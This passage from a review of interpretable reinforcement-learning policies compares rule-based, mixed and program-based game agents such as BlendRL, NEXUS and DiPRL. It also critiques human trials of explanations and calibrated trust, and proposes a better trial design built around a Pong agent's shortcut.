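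GPT-4 then explained why the agent moved up in one state of Pong. It reported that the decision was far more sensitive to the opponent's position than to the ball's, which the researchers took as a sign that the agent exploits its opponent's fixed behaviour. But the explanation's conclusion lists the ball's upward path first and says that the agent had to move up to hit it, which would be plausible for any Pong player. Someone who read only the conclusion would miss the shortcut the analysis had found. The researchers acknowledge some mistakes and leave measuring the quality of the explanations to future work. A useful test would be to give GPT-4 two policies that play alike, one that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle, and see whether its conclusions differ.

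### Mixing rules with a network

If rules cannot express everything that good play requires, a neural network can supply the rest. *BlendRL* combines the two in every decision:

π(a) = β · π_neural(a) + (1 − β) · π_logic(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, and β, between 0 and 1, is the network's share of control. The network takes pixels as input, and the rules take a list of objects. Suppose β is 0.8, the network gives firing a probability of 0.9 and moving up 0.1, and the rules give moving up a probability of 1. The agent then fires with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and moves up with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28.

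A second set of weighted rules determines β. In Kangaroo, control shifts to the network when a monkey or coconut is nearby and to the first set of rules when the surroundings are empty. GPT-4o wrote both sets of rules and the code for their predicates, and training adjusts the rule weights together with the network. The training objective also favors values of β that are not too close to 0 or 1, so that both the network and the first set of rules keep some influence.

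The formula shows how much of a decision stays opaque. Someone who knows the rules and β but cannot read the network knows only that the probability of an action lies between (1 − β) · π_logic(a) and that value plus β. In the example, the probability of moving up could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. With β = 0.1, the range would be 0.9 to 1. Because enemies raise β, the rules explain a lot about how the agent walks to a ladder and very little about how it fights. BlendRL adds importance maps for the network's part, but such maps did not reveal the shortcut in Pong.

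The researchers deliberately did not tell GPT-4o that the player can punch monkeys in Kangaroo or shoot in Seaquest, to see whether the network would make up for the missing rules. In Seaquest, BlendRL scored 4,204, compared with 837 for the network-only PPO agent and 64 for NUDGE, which used the same rules as BlendRL. The paper lists the human average as 4,425, which would make BlendRL nearly as good as a person, but the INSIGHT paper lists a human average of 20,182.

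BlendRL's best-known result, 12,619 points in Kangaroo against a human average of 2,739, should be treated with more caution. The researchers report using a modified version of the game, with no falling coconuts, random starting positions, and a first level that repeats. When a team that included two of BlendRL's four authors later tested it on a reprogrammed version of the game, it scored only 1,956.

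### Rules that choose among neural skills

That later test comes from Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, who introduced an alternative called NEXUS. Its rules choose what the agent should be trying to do, and a neural network then chooses the moves. In Seaquest, the agent has three skills, and these rules pick one at every step:

1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, go to the surface.
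2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue it.
4. Otherwise, fight.

Each skill is a separate network with its own reward. GPT-4o drafted the rules and rewards from the game's manual, and the researchers then adjusted thresholds, priorities and rewards by hand. GPT-4o's first draft for the surfacing skill, for example, gave 2 points for reaching the surface with six divers and 0.5 for reaching it when oxygen was low. All skills learn from everything the agent does, including steps controlled by another skill.

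Emunds and colleagues also built two variants. In the neural one, a network picks the skill. In the neuro-symbolic one, rules determine which skills are allowed, and a network chooses among those. Some average results over six training runs, with older methods for comparison:

| Agent | Seaquest | Seaquest without enemies | Kangaroo | Kangaroo: level completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 0 | 550 | 33% |
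| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 0 | 1,889 | 71% |
| NEXUS, rules | 2,229 | 9,417 | 1,030 | 84% |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2,186 | 2,483 | 909 | 86% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 113 | 1,522 | 110% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 24,756 | 1,956 | 102% |

The neural variant is the most informative comparison because it also has separate skills and differs mainly in using a network to choose among them. Replacing that network with four readable rules did not weaken the agent in ordinary Seaquest and made it far better in the version without enemies. In Kangaroo, the rules earned fewer points but got the agent further towards the child, which is the aim stated in the manual. Readability did not reduce playing strength here, though the rules contain knowledge from the manual that the network lacked.

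BlendRL beat both rule-based versions of NEXUS on every measure in the table except ordinary Seaquest, and NUDGE beat both versions in Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute the older methods' strength in the simplified games to detailed hand-written rules, which take more work to produce. BlendRL's results also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 29,438 in Seaquest without enemies.

For Seaquest, Emunds and colleagues count four rules with four conditions in NEXUS and 16 rules with 46 conditions in NUDGE. They calculate that a decision takes three checks on average in NEXUS and 23.6 in NUDGE. The comparison favors NEXUS because its rules only choose a skill, while NUDGE's rules choose the actual move. However, the figure for NUDGE assumes that a reader stops at the first rule that applies. NUDGE adds up the evidence from all its rules, so predicting its move can require checking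 all 46 conditions.

In the rule-based version, every individual move stays opaque. The rules explain why the agent is fighting, but not why it turned left or fired at that moment. In the neuro-symbolic version, the choice of skill is also opaque whenever the rules allow more than one, which happens often. A skill's name and reward describe what it was meant to learn, but its network may have learned a shortcut or another goal instead. Someone who reads "rescue divers" still has to test whether the network does that when the game changes.

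### Policies written as programs

Programs avoid this problem because all their behaviour is in the code, and in some games they are among the strongest players. As of 2023, programs had won the last three MicroRTS competitions, according to Bashir and colleagues. On Atari, INTERPRETER's copies matched their neural teachers in most of the games tested.

Training a program is difficult because a small change to its text can change its behaviour completely, which leaves no gradient to follow. One remedy is to train a weighted mixture of many possible programs, then keep the one with the highest weight. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) shows that this can fail because the program that is kept was only part of the mixture that produced the good score. If its weight is 0.6, the other 40 per cent of the mixture is discarded when training ends. In one task with a simulated four-legged robot,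 performance collapsed after this step and did not recover even when the program trained for as long again.

DiPRL avoids the sudden step by penalising the mixture's entropy H, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread. The weight lost at the end is at most 1 − e^(−H), so if training brings H down to 0.1, no more than 9.5 per cent of the weight can disappear. Hu and colleagues report performance comparable to neural policies. Their shortest example gets the maximum of 500 points in CartPole with a single test:

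−0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × speed − 6.6 × angle − 2.3 × turning speed > 0

If this holds, the cart moves left; otherwise it moves right. With the cart in the middle and everything at rest, a pole leaning 0.05 radians to the right gives −0.16 − 0.33 = −0.49, so the cart moves right, underneath the pole. Anyone with a calculator can work out what this policy will do in any state, but it is less obvious why the weights are 6.6 and 2.3.

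Language models now write such programs directly. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of producing programs for 14 games with continuous movement, from chases to football. The programs are written in a small special-purpose language with functions such as measuring the distance to the nearest object in a given direction. The first method systematically tries all short programs but skips equivalent ones, such as "if not b, do A, else B" and "if b, do B, else A". In the second, a coding agent, which is a language model that can run and revise its own code, writes the program. In the third, the coding agent writes an outline with gaps and uses the systematic search to fill them.

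Systematic search on one laptop processor outperformed the coding agent alone, and the combination clearly beat both. In one game, it found that a mouse should press a button repeatedly to fill the map with cheese before starting to eat. The programs also learned to steer around obstacles without a route-planning function.

Gumin and colleagues describe two related systems. PORTAL (2025) uses language models to write behaviour trees, a format common in the games industry, for thousands of 3D games. In Weng's Heuristic Learning (2026), a coding agent revises Python controllers after studying rewards, logs and replays, and the controllers' scores are competitive with PPO's. That is progress for readable policies, but PPO is a modest standard in some games, such as Seaquest, where PPO did worse than BlendRL, NEXUS and INSIGHT.

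### Do programs generalise better?

Supporters of programs often argue that programs cope better than networks when a game changes, which would make up for some loss of strength. In 2025, Levi Lelis, a co-author of the LINT study, and his group re-examined this claim using experiments from four earlier papers in which programs had generalised and networks had not. The networks generalised about as well as the programs after a few simple changes to their training. These included using simpler networks, giving them the same small set of inputs as the programs, and rewarding caution, such as driving more slowly in a racing game.

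The policies compared in the earlier experiments therefore differed in more than how they were written down. The same doubt applies to NUDGE's success in altered games, where its hand-written predicates gave it an advantage over PPO. Lelis's group does not rule out an advantage for programs, and proposes testing them on tasks that require operations that are easy for programs but hard for networks, such as using a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first.

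### Chess and Go

Readable policies are much further behind the strongest agents in chess and Go than on Atari. The rules that Krishnan and colleagues learned from beginners' chess games each recommend a single tactic and apply only in some positions. They are far from enough to play a whole game well, let alone to match KataGo or the best chess programs.

Chess programs became superhuman with rules that people could read. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions by features its designers had chosen, such as the safety of the king. But most of its strength came from searching around 200 million positions a second. Stockfish, one of the strongest programs today, added a neural network for judging positions in 2020 because it played better that way. In Go, programs with hand-written rules never got beyond amateur level, and the first program to beat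 a top professional, AlphaGo, combined neural networks with search.

Search can also make a program's moves hard to follow even when its code is readable. A person could understand every line of a program like Deep Blue and still be unable to work out its next move by hand, because that would mean repeating millions of evaluations. By Lipton's test, which is whether a person can work through a single decision, such a program is less readable than a small neural network.

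## What trials with people show

Researchers can use run times, file sizes and language models only to estimate how well people would understand a policy. A few have run trials with people, which measure four outcomes: whether people can predict what an agent will do, whether they can find its faults, whether they play better themselves, and how much they say they trust the agent. HackAtari also had human participants, but they only played the games and never saw an explanation.

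### Why trust can rise on its own

Someone studying the Pong program that uses the enemy's height in one of its six tests could trace the tests and predict every move correctly, yet never realise that the program will fail once the enemy stops following the ball. She could even win more games of ordinary Pong by adopting its method. If asked how much she trusts the program, she may rate it highly because she could follow every line. Three of the four outcomes could therefore look good even though she had missed the fault.

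People can also report more trust without doing better on any of the other three. They can give a rating in a few seconds without checking anything. A short program in a familiar language looks orderly, and readers may credit the agent for the clarity of the text. *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2021) cites a warning by Simone Stumpf and colleagues that people may rely too heavily on a system's explanations even when the system is inaccurate.

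The aim is therefore calibrated trust, meaning more trust in good agents and less in bad ones, rather than higher trust in general. Measuring it takes at least two agents of different quality, because an explanation that raises trust in any agent will look like a success if the trial includes only a good one. The trial also has to ask about trust in a specific situation, because the Pong program deserves trust in the ordinary game but not in LazyEnemy, the version in which the enemy stands still after returning the ball.

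### Nineteen experts rate four Pong policies

Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to compare four policies for Pong: a set of equations from INSIGHT, a long list of numerical rules from SCoBots, nine weighted logic rules from NUDGE and a short Python program from INTERPRETER. They rated each one from 0 to 10 for explainability, interpretability, trust and how easily they could correct it. INTERPRETER scored highest for explainability, interpretability and trust, and NUDGE came second. The paper shows the scores only in a chart.

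Participants were told in the questionnaire that they did not have to read the policies carefully, only understand the principle of each. Nobody had to predict a move or look for a mistake. The ratings therefore mostly reflect first impressions of four formats, so it is unsurprising that programmers preferred 20 lines of Python to equations with dozens of decimal coefficients.

Participants most trusted the program with the shortcut. The questionnaire printed it with the test on `Enemy.y` intact, but the ratings cannot show whether anyone noticed the test. The other three policies also refer to the enemy, so participants could not compare the program with one that did not mention the enemy.

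The trust question was also ambiguous. Participants had to rate whether they could check that the policy picks the correct action for the correct reasons, but the scale ran from "I do not trust" to "I fully trust". An expert who found the shortcut in the Python program and thought the program was easy to check could reasonably have chosen 10 based on the question's wording or 0 based on the scale's labels.

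All the participants were experts, and they judged policies for a single game. Kohler and colleagues call the study limited and say that future studies should include people outside machine learning.

### Tracing a tree in Ms. Pac-Man

Two related trials tested whether people can predict which action a surrogate will choose. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) fitted a decision tree to a PPO agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man and recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. In each of four rounds, participants received the tree and a game state, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. *ReShap*, a later paper by Qian, Zhao and Pengfei Guo, reports a trial of the same design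 with 50 people.

The tree's inputs are not ghosts or pellets but 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. One of the four questions in *ReShap* gives these values:

| Feature | Value in the question | Test in the tree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6,892.513 | at most 14,173.283? | yes |
| 4 | 765.015 | at most 2,304.729? | yes |
| 2 | 6,187.522 | at most 6,694.608? | yes, so action 7 |

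The tests in this table come from Qian and Zhao's earlier tree. The example path through the tree printed in *ReShap* tests features 13, 7 and 11 instead, with thresholds of about 20 or less, so the 50 participants probably worked with the earlier tree.

Someone who had never seen Ms. Pac-Man could answer this question correctly by comparing three pairs of numbers. That is simulatability in the narrow sense of working out one decision. A correct answer is not evidence that the person knows what the agent is reacting to, since nobody knows what feature 12 stands for. Both papers list the missing meaning of the features as a limitation.

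Qian and Zhao conclude that their approach substantially improves human understanding of the agent, but their trial had neither a group without the tree nor a test before participants saw it, so it could not measure an improvement. *ReShap* has no such comparison either, and it reports accuracy, response times and trust ratings only as charts. Response times are especially hard to interpret alone, because participants may answer quickly when the tree is clear or when they are being careless.

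Both papers describe a "trust calibration" task in which people watch paired clips of the original network and the tree, then rate their trust in each. But their accounts of the experiment itself mention only a rating of the tree. Even if participants did compare the clips, the task could not have tested calibration properly, because the tree plays about as well as the network and neither trial included a faulty agent that participants should have trusted less.

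*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes a better way to measure how well people predict an agent's actions. Participants watch a video of a car and predict its actions, then repeat the same tasks with an explanation in one of four formats. Comparing the two rounds shows how much people improve, although some of the improvement could come from practice. Adding a group that repeats the tasks without an explanation would show how much practice contributes.

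### What trials of other explanations found

Several trials of explanations other than rules or trees have stronger designs. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, divided 124 non-experts into four groups and tested how well they understood an agent in a simple strategy game. One group saw importance maps, another saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group. Without a control group, the trial could easily have made the maps or the bars alone look useful.

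Better understanding does not always help people make decisions. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), participants saw counterfactual images, which are game screens altered so that the agent would have acted differently. The images helped them understand different agents' strategies, and they earned 50 per cent of the possible points on this task. In earlier studies, participants earned 37 per cent with importance maps and 60 per cent with explanations that split up the expected reward, though scores from separate studies are only roughly comparable. The images did not help people choose the right agent for a given job, and participants were not satisfied with them. The researchers suggest that the images took too much effort to interpret.

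In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can find out why an agent fails. The agent had to make coffee in a small world based on Minecraft, following odd recipes with ingredients such as lava. In each of four scenarios, the researchers removed, moved or blocked an object. The agent had never met such changes in training, and it failed. All 70 participants watched a video and saw four snapshots of the agent at work. The 37 in the treatment group also saw generated images of how the world would have had to look for the agent to act correctly. To identify the cause, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

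The treatment group identified the causes significantly better, found the task less taxing and reported more trust, even though they had watched the agent fail all four times. They may have trusted it more because they now knew when it would work, which would be sensible. Or their answers may only show that they liked the explanations, because one item in the trust survey, "I am wary of the tool", could refer to either the agent or the explanation. Including a second agent that deserved more trust than the first would have helped to separate these possibilities.

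*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) compared a better policy with a worse one. Some participants saw what each policy does in its critical states, the situations where the choice of action matters most. Others saw its actions in randomly chosen states, and others watched a one-minute recording of each policy. People who saw random states rated the two policies about the same. People who saw critical states favoured the better policy on all five survey questions, and those who watched recordings did so less consistently. However, there was only weak evidence that the type of material affected answers to the question about trust (p = 0.1).

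The researchers also asked participants whether they would take control from the policy in certain situations. The critical-states group took control from the worse policy more often than from the better one, as calibrated trust requires, so the critical states helped them tell the policies apart. But in the critical situations, this group was less likely than the others to take control from either policy, including the worse one.

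### Michie's criterion: do the rules teach?

An older line of research judges machine-learned rules by whether people who study them get better at the task. In the 1980s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, distinguished three levels of machine learning. A weak system improves with more data. A strong system also represents what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong system can also teach this to people, who then do measurably better than if they had studied the examples alone. A readable policy such as NUDGE's reaches the strong level once the program prints its rules, but only a trial with people can show that it reaches the ultra-strong level.

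Michie had reason to separate the last two. In the early 1980s, programs learned decision trees for chess endgames from features people had carefully chosen. Michie reported in 1983 that the trees were so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues first demonstrated ultra-strong machine learning in 2018, according to Ai and colleagues. Participants learning a concept from examples classified new cases better after seeing logic rules that a program had learned from the same examples. Ai and colleagues then used a game to test whether such rules can also do harm.

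The research began with Noughts and Crosses (tic-tac-toe). A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning by playing the game. It had three concepts to build on: making a move, having won, and the number of pairs a player has. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Under the rule for winning in two moves, X makes a move that leaves X with exactly two pairs and O with none. O can't win at once and can block only one of the pairs, so X completes the other.

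The first three trials, with students at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and online workers, found no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues suspect that most adults already knew the game too well to improve, and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils. They therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, which has the same underlying structure but which few people would recognise. The nine squares become territories on three islands, each territory marked with resources, and a player wins by controlling a whole island or three copies of one resource.

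Ninety online workers took part. Each answered 15 questions about the best move, trained on nine positions, and then answered rotated and mirrored versions of the same 15 questions. During training, everyone chose between two moves and learned which was right. The treatment group also received explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had translated from MIPlain's rules with some manual adjustments. The main analysis covers the 58 people whose first scores were close to average, 29 in each group:

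| Position | MIPlain's rule in words | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | No significant difference |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Better than the group without explanations (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, so that the opponent has to block it, and then be able to win in two | Worse after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

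The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The usual threshold is 0.05, but making three comparisons raises the probability that at least one will fall below it by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by three, to 0.017. Only the harm meets this stricter threshold, so the trial is somewhat better evidence that rules can confuse people than that rules can teach them. A further trial with students at the University of Bamberg had only seven people in one group and two in the other, too few to support a firm conclusion.

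Some participants also had to describe the strategies behind their moves. For wins in two moves, 2 of 37 descriptions from online workers who had explanations were of high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from those who did not. Among the students, 9 of 23 descriptions were of high quality with explanations and 1 of 9 without. For wins in three moves, nobody gave a high-quality description.

### The cognitive window

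Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window", a range in which rules are simple enough to learn and also save effort. The window limits both the size of the rules and the effort of using them.

The size bound treats learning as a search through all the rule sets a person might consider. In MIPlain's case, each rule follows one of four templates and has three places to fill, one in the head and two in the body. With two predicates to choose from, that makes 4 × 2³ = 32 possible rules. For a set of n rules, the number of possibilities is 32ⁿ, or in general

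mⁿ · p^((1+j)n)

where m is the number of templates, p the number of predicates and j the maximum number of conditions in a rule. From the participants' written descriptions, Ai and colleagues estimate that the online workers could handle two rules and the students four. That corresponds to 1,024 and about a million possibilities. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules, or about 34 billion. Beyond the size bound, they predict, people pick up only fragments of the strategy, and half-learned rules make them play worse than if they had worked things out for themselves.

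The effort bound compares the work of applying a rule with the work of solving the problem from the bare rules of the game. Ai and colleagues count the symbols a person would have to process at each step. A Noughts and Crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each square. Asking for a legal move on a given board takes 12 symbols, the answer with both boards filled in takes 21, and confirming it takes 1, for a total of 34. A rule that doesn't reduce the total should bring no benefit. Players would have followed the rule "Complete a line" anyway, which fits the lack of improvement for wins in one move. Counting pairs saves work because players no longer have to imagine each of the opponent's replies.

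The window fits the results, but this was hardly an independent test, because the researchers estimated how many rules people can handle from the same trial whose results the estimate is meant to explain. They also compared only three strategies, and winning in three moves requires looking further ahead as well as learning more rules. A stronger test would be to fix the bounds first and then predict the results for a new game.

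MIPlain is symbolic throughout, so none of these rules came from a neural network, and they describe correct play in a game that a computer can solve completely. Rules copied from a network may be longer, less exact or wrong, and a student would learn the mistakes too. For example, a person who learned Pong from the unedited INTERPRETER program would learn to watch the enemy's paddle.

The limits of two and four rules don't apply directly to other policies either, because participants in the Island Game had to remember what they had learned, while someone checking an agent can consult its rules. But the comparison suggests that few people could learn to play from EXPIL's 101 rules for Loot, and that even the nine NUDGE rules in the Pong survey might be too many to learn at once.

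### How to test the claim about trust

Advocates of readable policies claim that reading an agent's rules helps people judge when to rely on it. The two versions of Kohler and colleagues' Pong program are almost ideal for testing this claim, because both play ordinary Pong equally well but only the edited version copes with LazyEnemy.

Half the participants would watch a recording of one of the programs playing ordinary Pong. The other half would watch the same recording and also read the program. Within each half, the researchers would randomly assign participants to the sound version or the one with the shortcut, without telling them that some programs are faulty. Participants would then say how far they would rely on the agent in ordinary Pong and in several altered games, such as LazyEnemy, one with a faster ball and one with new colours. Listing several changes avoids giving away which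 one matters. Participants would also predict some of the agent's moves and describe any weakness they had noticed. To measure reliance as well as opinion, the researchers could offer each person a choice between a fixed payment and a larger one that depends on the agent winning at LazyEnemy.

These invented average ratings for trust in LazyEnemy show why the trial needs both versions:

| | Sound program | Program with the shortcut | Difference |
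|---|---|---|---|
| People who only watch | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Readers, if rules merely reassure | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Readers, if rules calibrate trust | 8 | 3 | 5 |

If a trial used only the sound program, the two groups of readers would look the same. If it used both programs but reported only an overall average, the calibrated readers would seem to have failed, because their average of 5.5 is lower than the average for people who only watched. The important measure is how much larger the difference between the two programs is for readers than for watchers.

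Measuring this takes more people than most existing trials had. If ratings typically vary by 2 points around their average, a trial needs about 32 people in each of the four groups, or 128 in total, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 2 points. Detecting an effect of 1 point with the same probability would take about 500 people in total.

More groups in the trial would make the result more informative. One group could read a plausible description of the agent with no information about the shortcut, to show how much trust comes from having any explanation at all. Another could learn beforehand that the enemy follows the ball, since the test on `Enemy.y` looks harmless to someone who doesn't know why it works. A third could spend the same time testing the agent in altered games without reading anything. If this group judged the agent as well as the readers did, rules would have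 no advantage over testing for this purpose. The researchers would also have to repeat the trial with other shortcuts and games, because one conspicuous line in a short program is an easy case.

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) comes closest to this design. Its participants, who were not machine-learning experts, played Space Invaders for five minutes, then watched one episode by a normal agent and one by a flawed agent, without knowing which was which. The researchers asked them what the flawed agent could not see: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Participants then studied 20 game screens with counterfactual images, ten for each agent.

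In that trial, one agent had a planted fault, and people watched the agents before they saw any explanation. But they were told that one agent's sensors were malfunctioning, so they knew to look for a fault, and the explanations were images instead of rules. The critical-states trial measured trust in a better and a worse policy, but people saw what the policies did, not the rules behind their actions. The trials in which people read rules, trees or programs had no planted fault, and none compared these readers with people who only watched the agent play.
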